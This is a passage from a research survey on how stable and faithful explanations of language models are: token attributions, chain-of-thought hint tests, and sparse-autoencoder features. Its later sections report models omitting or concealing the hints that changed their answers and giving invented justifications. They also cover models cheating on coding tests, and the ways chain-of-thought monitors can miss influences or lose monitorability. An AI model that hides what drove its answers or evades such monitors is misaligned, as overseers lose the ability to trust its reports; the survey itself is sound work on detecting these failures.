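Two random selections of a quarter of a long text's tokens have an overlap of about 0.14, so the trained models agreed far more than expected by chance. An overlap of 0.65 means the two lists share nearly four fifths of their tokens.

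The comparison with untrained models makes the gradient result look much worse. The gradient scores of a trained classifier matched those of an untrained one just as well as they matched those of its trained twin. Their stability therefore owes little to what the upper layers learnt, and probably comes from the text and the encoder. SHAP's overlap fell by more than half, so its scores do depend on the training of those layers. Anyone who looked only at the trained pairs would have ranked plain gradients slightly above SHAP for stability. (The "untrained" models still had pretrained encoders, though, so it is reasonable for some of the explanation to survive.)

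Zafar and colleagues also ran a deletion test on the untrained models. For every method, removing the words it identified changed the prediction sooner than removing random words did. They count this against the methods, which seems harsh, because an untrained classifier still computes its output from the words, however arbitrarily, and a faithful method should find the words that affect that output.

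The differences between trained twins may also come from the models rather than the methods. Exact Shapley values depend only on a model's outputs for the text and its partial versions, so two models with identical outputs would get identical scores. If the scores differ by more than sampling noise, the models must respond differently to some partial texts, even though they give the whole text the same label.

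Redundancy is one likely reason, as Zafar and colleagues suggest. When a review contains several words of praise, one classifier may rely on "great" and its twin on "love". In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking of collinear features (roughly, features that carry the same information) can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" here appears to mean that the ranking orders every pair, which differs from Bilodeau's sense. They also prove that a collinear pair is equally likely to be ranked in either order. They checked the proofs by computer, which confirms the logic but doesn't show that words in a review behave like collinear features.

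Random seeds also affect explanations of models that don't process text. In *Signal or noise*, a study of models that classify electrocardiograms, attributions from models with different seeds had an average correlation of only 0.52, although all the models performed well.

### Sampling noise and the choice of measure

SHAP and LIME add sampling noise of their own. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) ran SHAP on the same text and model ten times scoring tokens and ten times scoring whole sentences. On film reviews, the typical overlap between runs was 0.62 to 0.67 higher for sentences, depending on the encoder. Since overlap cannot exceed 1, the overlap for tokens was at most about 0.38 on at least half of the reviews. That is lower than the 0.68 the earlier study found between two different BERT classifiers on film reviews, so the two studies' figures are not directly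 comparable.

The result also depends on how researchers measure the similarity between explanations. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, searched for small changes to a text that would change LIME's explanation of a DistilBERT classifier without changing the predicted label. Their program replaced words with near neighbours and kept the replacements that most reduced the similarity between the old and new explanations. The search counted as a successful attack if the similarity fell to a chosen threshold.

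In one example, only two words changed in a patient's description of symptoms: "lot" became "lots" and "vomit" became "puked". "Heartburn" stayed at the top of LIME's list, "puked" replaced "vomit" in third place, and "eat" fell from second place to fourth. The two explanations had a Jaccard overlap of 0.72. Their similarity was 0.10 by a stricter measure, which checks whether each position holds the same word.

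Rank-biased overlap is a compromise that gives more weight to the top of the list:

RBO = (1 − p) × Σ p^(d−1) × (words shared by the two top-d lists) / d

The sum runs over list lengths d = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The comparison between the top word of each list gets half the weight when p = 0.5 and a tenth when p = 0.9. The table shows how often attacks succeeded when the similarity threshold was 50%.

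| Measure of similarity | Tweets (about 11 words) | Symptom descriptions (about 29 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Same word in the same position | 100% | 100% |
| Jaccard overlap | 88% | 98% |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5 | 40% | 24% |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 7% | 8% |
| Jaccard overlap with partial credit for synonyms | 0% | 8% |

LIME appears very unstable in the first row and fairly stable in the last. Plain Jaccard overlap counts "vomit" as lost when "puked" replaces it, although most readers would regard the two as the same reason. Burger and colleagues therefore gave partial credit for synonyms, and nearly all the attacks that had succeeded under plain Jaccard then failed. They attribute the 100% in the first row mainly to LIME's own sampling, which changes the ranking of words even when the attack contributes little.

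These results come from a deliberate search for bad cases, so they don't show how often ordinary rewording would change an explanation. The search also didn't always preserve meaning. Even at the strictest threshold, one reworded text described a patient "assuming headaches" and taking "agony relievers". The experiments covered only short texts because film reviews would have needed about 125 days of computation.

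### Typos, deletions and paraphrases

The largest of the 2026 studies, *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), tested ordinary noise instead of attacks. The researchers work at Workday, which sells software for personnel and finance departments. They assumed that a customer can send texts to a model and see the label probabilities, but cannot look inside the model.

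Their explanations are removal scores, based on the probability of the label the model originally predicted. The encoders give label probabilities directly. For decoders, the text-generating models behind chatbots, the researchers put the text into a fixed prompt and read the probabilities of the possible label words.

They then altered each text in six ways: swapping neighbouring characters, deleting characters, replacing words with synonyms, deleting words, shuffling nearby words, and translating the text into German and back. Testing each alteration at three levels of severity, on 200 texts from each of three datasets and with six models, gave 64,800 comparisons. The flip rate is the share of texts for which the most important word changed.

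| Model | Parameters | Flip rate | Flip rate when the label stayed the same | Overlap of top five words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 0.475 | 0.471 | 0.616 |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 0.465 | 0.465 | 0.604 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.147 | 0.125 | 0.849 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.150 | 0.133 | 0.850 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.866 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 0.083 | 0.075 | 0.894 |

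The decoders' average flip rate, 0.125, was 73% lower than the encoders' 0.470. Among decoders, the rate fell from an average of 0.149 at 7–8 billion parameters to 0.083 at 70 billion.

The type of change mattered at least as much as the model. Deleting words gave a flip rate of 0.834 for encoders and 0.198 for decoders, and shuffling them gave 0.692 and 0.221. Synonym replacement and back-translation preserved the meaning, and both kinds of model almost always kept the same top word, with flip rates of about 0.03 for encoders and 0.02 for decoders. Decoders were therefore much more stable only when the text was damaged by deletion or shuffling.

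Some flips are unavoidable, because when the most important word is deleted, another has to take its place. The three severity levels delete 5%, 10% and 20% of the words, so this should happen in up to about 12% of cases on average, which could account for more than half of the decoders' flip rate of 0.198. Also, the published formula compares the position of the top word rather than the word itself, so taken literally, it would count a flip whenever deleting an earlier word shifted the top word.

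The study cannot show that architecture explains why decoders are more stable, because its smallest decoder has 56 times as many parameters as its larger encoder. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated architecture from scale, which would require testing small decoders or large encoders. Comparisons within a model family are better evidence about scale. Llama's rate fell from 0.150 to 0.083 in the larger model, and Qwen's fell from 0.147 to 0.119, but the study tested only two sizes per family.

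The encoder figures are also open to doubt. RoBERTa kept its label in 100.0% of cases on all three datasets, even though some texts had lost a fifth of their words. A classifier that gave nearly every text the same label, perhaps because it had not been trained for the task, would produce the same result. Zhang and colleagues say that encoders met accuracy thresholds in their own application, but they report no accuracies and don't describe training the encoders on these datasets.

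The tie-breaking rule could also make the decoder figures too favourable. When several words tie as most important, the researchers choose the leftmost. If a model were so confident that deleting any single word left its probability unchanged, all the words would tie and the first would always be chosen. A count of ties would show whether this happened.

Two other studies from 2026 tested rewording. Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, replaced about a fifth of the words with synonyms and found that a similarity score for BERT's SHAP explanations fell by 11–14%. The score compares explanations of different texts that share a label, not explanations of a text and its own paraphrase. On one set of film-review sentences it was only 0.11 before any rewording, which is unsurprising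 because two positive reviews may praise a film in different words. The drop to 0.09 is therefore weak evidence of whether a given explanation would survive a paraphrase.

*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) aims to identify which user turn in a conversation, and which words within it, led a model to give an unsafe answer. After every user turn was paraphrased, the score for finding the turn (F1, which combines missed turns and false alarms) fell from 61.9 to 46.9 out of 100, while the score for finding the words fell only from 91.4 to 88.0. The advantage of this test over the others is that it compares explanations with labelled evidence, so it measures accuracy as well as change. But it keeps the original labels after the paraphrase, which assumes that the same turn is still responsible.

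### Unstable model or unstable explanation

That assumption may be false. If the model processes the new wording differently, a faithful explanation has to change too. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reviews evidence that wording affects models' answers to political questions. Haller and others found paraphrases that reversed a model's answer, and Ceron and others found that larger models were steadier but still sensitive to wording.

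Researchers usually hold the prediction fixed, so that a change in the explanation cannot be due to a change in the label. Zafar and colleagues compared explanations only where both classifiers chose the same label, Burger and colleagues required the label to stay the same in their search, and Zhang and colleagues calculated a separate flip rate for cases where the label did not change. But an unchanged label does not show that the model reached it in the same way.

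Suppose a review contains "great" and "love", and a typo turns "great" into "graet". The model may still predict "positive", but now because of "love" alone. The most important word has then changed even though the label has not, and the explanations from before and after the typo are both right. Even an unchanged probability would not show that the model still uses the same words, since the two invented models above both gave "not bad" 0.8 and only one of them used "bad".

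The problem is especially clear in the Workday study, which measures the stability of the models much more than that of an explanation method. Removal scores involve no random sampling, and the researchers ran the models deterministically where they could. Apart from flips caused by ties or by how positions are counted, any flip must therefore come from a change in how the model responds to the text.

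The ten SHAP runs changed only the method's random seed, so any differences between their explanations come from SHAP rather than the model. Using more samples will reduce this noise, but if the model itself relies on different words after a typo, more samples will only measure that change more precisely. An auditor may object in either case. Zhang and colleagues report that auditors flagged encoder explanations because correcting a typo significantly altered the reason given for a risk flag.

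### Ways to make attributions more stable

One remedy is to score sentences instead of words. In *More Than Words*, Zafar and colleagues repeated the seed test with SHAP on film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles. In eight of twelve combinations of dataset and encoder, trained models that differed only in their random seed overlapped more on sentences than on tokens. In ten of the twelve, trained and untrained models overlapped less on sentences. Both differences favour sentences. The four exceptions in the seed test were all on Wikipedia articles, where the overlap was 4 to 25 points lower for sentences than for tokens.

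Much of the gain across repeated runs came from SHAP being able to try every subset of sentences. A text of ten sentences has only 1,024 subsets, and the researchers allowed more than 2,000 samples. When they instead added up the token scores within each sentence, the totals often varied more than the token scores did. Sentence scores are also less informative, since a high score for "The acting is not bad but the plot drags" doesn't show which half mattered. Nor are coarser explanations always more stable. In the paraphrase test on unsafe conversations, scores for whole turns were less stable than scores for words.

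Averaging reduces only the source of variation that is averaged over. Averaging four times as many independent SHAP runs should roughly halve the sampling noise. SmoothGrad, which averages over altered inputs, did not increase the overlap between trained twins, which was 0.67 against 0.68 for plain gradients. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging SHAP scores over an ensemble of separately trained models, which reduces variation due to the random seed. But if one model relies on "great" and another on "love", the average assigns some importance to both words and describes neither model. The average is a reasonable summary of what models trained this way tend to use, but it does not adequately explain to an applicant why one particular model rejected her.

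A more ambitious approach changes the model so that people can test its explanations. Madsen and colleagues (2024) describe work that includes partial texts in a model's training, so that deletion tests no longer give it unfamiliar inputs. Researchers can also search directly for the explanation that scores best on the test. The approach needs no special architecture, and Madsen and others have used it with RoBERTa. It yields a model that a company can deploy, unlike retraining a copy just for the test.

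The extra training this approach requires must not make the model worse at its task, and searching through sets of words is slow because the number of sets grows quickly with the length of the text. The approach makes faithfulness easier to measure, but it does not guarantee stability, since several explanations of a redundant text may score equally well. Customers who can use a model only through an API cannot retrain it themselves and have to rely on the provider to have done it.

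## Whether explanations written by the model are stable and faithful

A model writes its reasons as it writes any other text, so they will match the computation behind its answer only if training happens to have favoured accurate explanations. Some common training may favour inaccurate ones. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores whole responses by how much people would like them. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) collected responses in which a misleading remark in the prompt had changed the answer. Some responses acknowledged the remark's influence, while others gave an invented factual argument. The companies' reward models are not public, so the study used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to score the responses. It usually gave the invented arguments higher scores, in one example nine points against zero.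 This is only indirect evidence about real training, but the result is easy to understand, because repeating a professor's opinion looks like a weaker reason than a confident factual argument.

Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, write a long chain of thought before they answer. R1's training mainly rewarded correct final answers, so it neither penalised nor directly rewarded the model for admitting what had influenced its answer.

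Reasons that a model gives after its answer cannot have caused that answer, and reasons it gives beforehand may not have caused it either. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes a test in which researchers cut the chain of thought after each sentence and make the model answer immediately. If the model already reaches its final answer after two of ten sentences, the other eight probably contributed nothing. Reasoning that the model writes after its conclusion is settled is called post-hoc. Post-hoc reasoning can still be accurate, and reasoning that affected the answer can still misrepresent why the model gave it.

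### The hint test

Turpin and others introduced the most widely used test of these explanations in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as a suggested answer, and found that models followed them on a range of reasoning tasks without mentioning them in their stated reasons. Chua and Evans's version has four steps:

1. Ask a question and record the answer. One question asks which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash, and the model correctly chooses "Mississippian".
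2. Ask again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is "Hohokam".
3. Keep the case only if the answer changes to "Hohokam".
4. Have a second language model judge whether the reasoning says that the professor's opinion influenced the answer. Repeating the sentence about the professor is not enough.

The result is the share of switched answers for which the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint. Models also switch answers by chance in about 1–5% of cases, so Chua and Evans used hints with a larger effect, typically 10–30% for reasoning models.

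DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the professor in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a model built on the same base without the reasoning training. The rate depended heavily on the hint. R1's rate was 25% when a black square marked the right option in several example questions and then a possibly wrong one in the real question. The rate was near zero for every model when the user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?"

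Chen and others at Anthropic (2025) added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on twelve models with publicly available weights and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model size explained little of this variation.

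R1's rate in Young's study was 74.8%, almost double the figure from Chen and others. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier test, and that his judge was more lenient. Rates from different studies therefore cannot be compared directly.

The same responses can produce very different faithfulness rates depending on how they are classified. Young classified them in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program accepted any response containing certain keywords and sent only the rest to three other models.

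| Hint | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by keywords and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

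The professor's opinion is the second least acknowledged hint in one column and the most acknowledged in the other. Keywords probably explain much of this difference, since a response can mention a professor without saying that his opinion decided the answer. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), reports overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6% for three classifiers on the same 10,276 cases. Young did not check any of the classifiers against hand-made labels, so the study cannot show which is most accurate.

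Responses can also switch to the hinted option by chance, which affects the rates. Only about 11% of responses switched after the hint about an earlier answer. If 1% of all responses would have switched without the hint, roughly a tenth of the observed switches were not caused by it, and their explanations had no influence to acknowledge.

A reasoning model produces a chain of thought and a final reply, and users often read only the reply. By a keyword count, the chain of thought mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of Young's cases, and the reply in only 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young describes this gap as suppression, though a reply to a multiple-choice question may be too short to include much. In a further analysis, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) found that neither the chain of thought nor the reply acknowledged the hint in 11.8% of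 the cases where models had followed it.

### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

Few real prompts contain planted hints. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested fifteen models on 4,834 pairs of plainly worded questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, published at ICML 2026. Each pair contained the same comparison in both directions, so one answer must be yes and the other no. For example, one question was whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro, an Argentine salt flat, and the other was whether the salt flat is south of the river.

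Gemini 2.5 Flash often answered no to both questions. For the first, it reasoned that the river is in the northern hemisphere and the salt flat in the southern. For the second, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. It did not mention in either explanation that the order of the names made a difference.

The researchers sampled ten responses to each question. They counted a pair of questions as unfaithful if accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general lean towards yes or no on similar questions. The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

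Claude 3.7 Sonnet thus looks poor on Chen and colleagues' test and almost perfect on Arcuschin and colleagues' test, but the two rates have different denominators. Chen and colleagues counted only cases in which a hint had changed the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues divided by all the pairs, including those where the model had no bias to disclose, and their thresholds excluded weak biases.

Some of the contradictions may come from faulty recall rather than unfaithful reasoning. A reworded question can lead a model to recall a different release date for a film, and its reasoning may then follow faithfully from the wrong date. In the typical model, about half of the flagged pairs involved only changed facts, while 18% involved a changed argument with the same facts, which faulty recall cannot explain. Arcuschin and colleagues also report that probes could partly detect the bias before the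 reasoning began. Ambiguous questions may also cause contradictions. Stricter filtering lowered the rates from 3.2–19.6% in earlier versions of the study to 0.04–13.5%. The researchers estimate that about 2% of the remaining data is still ambiguous, so the lowest rates may reflect flaws in the questions.

They also found that models took unjustified shortcuts when solving problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. On one problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried a single example for n = 2, claimed a "careful examination of the constraints", and concluded that no solution exists for any n of 2 or more. The final answer was correct, but the text contained no such examination. Reasoning models took such shortcuts less often than their ordinary counterparts in all three families tested.

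### Explanations of recommendations

Another kind of test changes the input slightly and measures how much the explanation changes. In *RobustExplain*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave four models the shopping histories of invented customers and a recommended product for each, and asked why the product suited the customer. They then asked again after altering the history in five ways: adding random clicks, shuffling the order, adding items from categories the customer rarely used, replacing part of the history with items from other categories, and removing details such as dates.

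The score combines four comparisons between the old and new explanations. One measures the similarity of their word counts, which the study calls semantic similarity, and another the Jaccard overlap of their keywords. The third, BLEU, is a measure from machine translation that counts shared sequences of words. The fourth compares length:

length score = 1 − (difference in length) / (length of the longer explanation)

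| Comparison | Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | Qwen 2.5, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.638 | 0.612 |
| Keywords | 0.512 | 0.489 |
| Word sequences (BLEU) | 0.405 | 0.387 |
| Length | 0.742 | 0.721 |
| Overall | 0.532 | 0.519 |

Llama had the best overall score, 0.532. Length was the most stable of the four comparisons for every model, but this is not evidence of stable reasons, because a model that receives the same instructions each time will tend to write about the same amount, whatever it says. "We suggest this phone because you often buy electronics" and "We suggest this phone because you rarely buy books" both have nine words, so their length score is a perfect 1. In the study's data, length correlated only weakly with the other three comparisons (0.24 to 0.31).

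The overall score is hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a weighted average but do not give the weights, and no fixed weights fit their results. Llama leads Qwen by at least 0.018 on every comparison but by only 0.013 overall. With fixed weights, the overall lead could not be smaller than the smallest lead on any single comparison.

The study also reports no control in which a model explained the same unaltered history twice. If the wording varies between runs anyway, some of the instability is unrelated to the alterations. This may be happening, because the average score fell only from 0.533 for the mildest alterations to 0.524 for the most severe. Replacing up to half the history with other kinds of product should change a good explanation, but it lowered the score no more than shuffling the order did.

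Even a perfect score would not have shown that the explanations were faithful, because the prompt told the model which product to justify. The explanation did not have to reflect how that product was chosen.

### What an omission proves

The hint test treats an unmentioned hint as a sign that the explanation is unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the omission may only mean the explanation is incomplete. A short text cannot list everything that affected a computation spread over many layers, so even an accurate summary leaves things out.

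They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, whose reasoning failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of cases. Then they sampled many responses to each question. The probability of at least one in sixteen responses acknowledging the professor hint was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B, but below 50% for the two Llama models. For hints in metadata or black squares, extra samples barely raised this probability.

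They take the rise for the professor hint as evidence that the explanations are incomplete. It also shows that the explanations are unstable, since the same prompt sometimes produces an acknowledgement and sometimes doesn't. If every response had the same independent chance of acknowledging the hint, a chance of about 13% would be enough to give a 90% chance of at least one acknowledgement in sixteen attempts, and a user who read only one response would usually see none.

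Their better argument separates two routes by which a hint can change an answer:

direct effect = p(hint, old reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no hint, new reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning)

Here p is the probability of the hinted answer, and the new reasoning is what the model wrote after seeing the hint, which it doesn't mention. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three models on every task. Some of the hint's influence on the answer therefore came through the written reasoning, which did more than justify an answer already settled.

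But an explanation can pass on an influence without mentioning it. If the professor's opinion leads the model to write that the Hohokam built temple mounds, and that sentence then leads to the wrong answer, the explanation affects the answer but doesn't reveal the source of the error. It is fair to call this an "incomplete" description of the model's computation, but that is little help to a loan applicant if the explanation she receives omits the factor she could have challenged.

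Zaman and Srivastava's judge was also unreliable at detecting acknowledgements. It agreed with their labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. High agreement is easy to reach when most responses contain no acknowledgement. They repeated two of their other tests on responses that never used the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

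Alternative measures of faithfulness can also fail. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) measured how much the answer shifts when the reasoning is removed. The shift should be larger for a more faithful model, but in a comparison of two models, it was smaller for the more faithful one.

Parcalabescu and Frank object more generally that many supposed tests of faithfulness only measure whether a model's outputs agree with one another. A model could pass the hint test without any access to its own computation by learning to write "the professor's view influenced me" whenever a prompt mentions a professor. Cornish and Rogers provide some evidence of such habits. On logic puzzles, they found that R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones, which looks more like a convention about which hints to mention than a report of which hints it used.

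The same objection applies to reversed questions, since a model can answer both the original and the reversed version correctly and still give reasons unrelated to how it reached the answers. Arcuschin and colleagues accept this. They call their measure "behavioural faithfulness" and consider it necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of the computation. Failing a consistency test is therefore more informative than passing one. They recommend using written reasoning to discard unreliable answers, not to certify good ones.

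### When the model needs the written reasoning

A model's written reasoning can be useful evidence even when it is incomplete. A monitor, usually a second model that reads the chain of thought, only has to predict something specific, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. Baker and others found that monitors reliably caught advanced models cheating this way on coding tasks.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested three reasoning models and found that explanations can be useful without being faithful, or the reverse. When a prompt cited an authority, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed, but seven analyses of the models' internals did not isolate a compact mechanism for the change. On a task about security flaws, probes and deletion tests found relevant information inside the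 models, but a monitor did no better than always guessing the more common outcome.

Emmons and others argue that monitoring should work when a model cannot reach its answer without the written steps. Most hint tests use questions that models can answer directly, so the written reasoning is unnecessary and may just be a rationalisation. If a problem is hard enough, the model has to do part of the computation in the text, where a monitor can read it. In their own experiments under these conditions, monitoring was nearly perfect.

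Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, show that this argument needs a restriction. They gave models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 families difficult tasks, including medical diagnosis, and counted the reasoning as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without it. They then removed one attribute from the patient's record and calculated

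R = (p_with − p_without) / p_with

where p is the probability of the correct diagnosis with or without the attribute. With invented numbers, if a model is right 50% of the time when the record states the patient's sex and 30% when it does not, R is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. At least 40% of the correct diagnoses then owe something to that attribute, and the reasoning should mention it at least that often.

In the actual experiment, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses for which reasoning was necessary, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. There was almost no mention of these influences in the reasoning. Post-hoc rationalisation cannot explain this omission, because the model had no answer before it began writing. The method cannot show which individual diagnoses were affected.

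The explanation may be that a model can need written steps for one part of a task but not for another. For example, it might have to write out the conversion of laboratory values but take the patient's sex into account in a single pass through the network. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to become reliable only when the factor of interest requires many consecutive steps, but they have not yet tested this. If they are right, a chain of thought is more likely to reveal a long, elaborate plan to cheat than a simple prejudice about a patient or applicant.

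### Frontier models in late 2026

The argument from necessity also weakens as models learn to do more without a chain of thought. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what three leading developers had published by mid-October 2026. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and said the model could complete many more tasks without a chain of thought. Google DeepMind described its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, as harder to monitor than earlier ones, though it said the reasoning remained legible and informative. Anthropic raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

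These statements rest largely on the developers' own private evaluations. The companies use different methods, so nobody can rank their models from the published results. Outsiders usually cannot repeat the tests without access to the raw reasoning. Still, the companies have little obvious reason to exaggerate such a weakness, and all three report a change in the same direction. The high acknowledgement rates that Young found in older models with public weights are therefore a poor guide to the newest systems.

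Training may reverse some of the loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that explicitly training models to write informative reasoning largely restored this quality where earlier training had damaged it, and helped monitors predict safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks. Turpin and others similarly trained models to admit when they exploit a flaw in a task, and undetected exploits fell from 88% to 6%. Zaman and Srivastava caution that the test cases closely resembled the training cases, so the models may have learned to report little beyond that kind of exploit.

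## Whether features and circuits found inside models are stable

Features and circuits come from a model's activations rather than from what the model writes about itself, but they still depend on the tools researchers use to extract them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is itself a neural network with a random starting point and its own settings, and researchers looking for a circuit must choose how to switch components off. Two careful teams may therefore reach different explanations of the same model.

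### How researchers train an SAE and label its features

An SAE rebuilds an activation from its list of features by adding up the features' directions in proportion to their entries in the list. Researchers want few non-zero entries, but the penalty in the training objective, λ‖z‖₁, adds up the entries' sizes rather than counting the non-zero ones. Barez and colleagues explain that this count usually stays the same when an entry changes slightly, so gradient-based training can't use it to improve the SAE. The sum of sizes does change, but an SAE could lower it by making every entry smaller and every direction longer, without reducing the number of non-zero entries. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at one. The penalty also reduces the entries of features that are clearly present, an effect called shrinkage. TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest entries,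 avoid shrinkage.

The penalty also influences which features an SAE learns. Take an activation with two coordinates, (1, 1). An SAE with one direction along each axis needs two entries of 1 to rebuild it, and their sizes add up to 2. With a third, diagonal direction, a single entry of about 1.41 is enough, so the diagonal lowers the penalty even though it adds no information. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves more generally that, under this penalty, when a feature occupies several dimensions, extra directions can improve the training objective even if the existing ones can already rebuild the feature exactly. In Mistral-7B, activations for the months of the year form a ring. Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 SAE features that respond to the names of months, and the twelve most important accounted for only 28% of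 the 77 features' activation, so inspecting any one of them would show only a small part of how the model represents months.

One language model labels a feature from the passages on which it is most active, and a second model, the judge, usually tests the label. Zhang and Wang (2026) describe in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* how the judge uses the label to predict how active the feature will be on new passages. The label scores well if the predictions are accurate.

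The test's result depends on which new passages are used. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles but is active on only about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of text will probably mention neither, so the test is unlikely to show that the label "Socrates" leaves out half of what the feature responds to.

A feature's label can also be broader than what the feature detects. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words starting with S that stays inactive on "short" because a more specific feature for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. Someone who trusted the label would wrongly conclude that the model had not registered the first letter. A linear probe trained to detect the letter can expose the error.

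Average label scores may hide the most important mistakes. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the features with the largest share of total activation were harder to interpret and more redundant than the others. The ten most frequently active features, out of thousands, accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activation on an input, and more than 30% in some SAEs.

### Rebuilding an activation without sharing the computation

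In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) call SAEs and similar tools "interpretable replacement networks", because researchers interpret the replacement and attribute the explanation to the model. An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations that the model has already computed, so it doesn't have to compute anything the way the model does. A transcoder comes closer, because it learns to predict the output of one of the model's MLPs from that MLP's input.

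Two systems can produce the same outputs through different computations. For example, one program can multiply by repeated addition and another by looking up the answer in a table, and their outputs will differ only for numbers missing from the table. Similarly, a transcoder may compute its outputs differently from the MLP, matching it on ordinary text but diverging on unusual text.

The difference matters for circuits too, because researchers now often trace them through a replacement for part of the model. Circuit Tracer, a tool by Ameisen and others, replaces a model's MLPs with transcoders whose features can affect several later layers, then graphs how those features influence one another on a single prompt. The tool keeps the model's own attention but holds the attention patterns fixed during this computation, so the graph does not show why the model attended to one word rather than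 another.

Researchers can check a replacement by running the model on the rebuilt activations. Barez and colleagues give a measure called loss recovery, which is equivalent to

recovery = (L_removed − L_rebuilt) / (L_removed − L_original)

where L is the model's average error in predicting the next token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that L is 3.0 for the original model, 10.0 when the activations are removed, and 3.35 when the SAE's reconstructions take their place. Recovery is 6.65/7, or 95%. But with the usual logarithmic error, a rise of 0.35 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 30% less probability than before. When Gao and others put the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4, its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with about 10% of the computing.

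### Measures of stability

Barez and colleagues propose measuring agreement across seeds by running a method several times and averaging the similarity of the results over all pairs of runs:

seed stability = average over pairs of runs of Align(F_i, F_j)

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compare SAE features from different training runs using Hungarian matching, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity between feature directions. This method gives a feature a partner even when nothing in the other run resembles it, so researchers also have to decide how similar two features must be to count as shared.

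A second measure, paraphrase consistency, applies to the effect s of a component on a behaviour, which is how far the behaviour weakens when a researcher replaces the component's activations with reference values:

consistency = 1 − (variance of s across paraphrases) / (average of s² across paraphrases)

The final score averages this over prompts. Suppose a component has effects of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 in three phrasings of one prompt. The mean is 0.5 and the variance is (0.09 + 0.01 + 0.16)/3 = 0.087. The mean square is (0.64 + 0.36 + 0.01)/3 = 0.337. The score for this prompt is 1 − 0.087/0.337, or about 0.74, although the effect nearly vanishes in the third phrasing.

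With more phrasings, a component can score high even if it has no effect in one of them. A component with the same effect in nine phrasings and none in the tenth scores 0.9. The score also depends only on the relative sizes of the effects, so 0.008, 0.006 and 0.001 would give 0.74 as well. An auditor who worries that a safeguard will fail on an unusual wording should therefore ask for the smallest effect as well as the score.

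### Different seeds, different features

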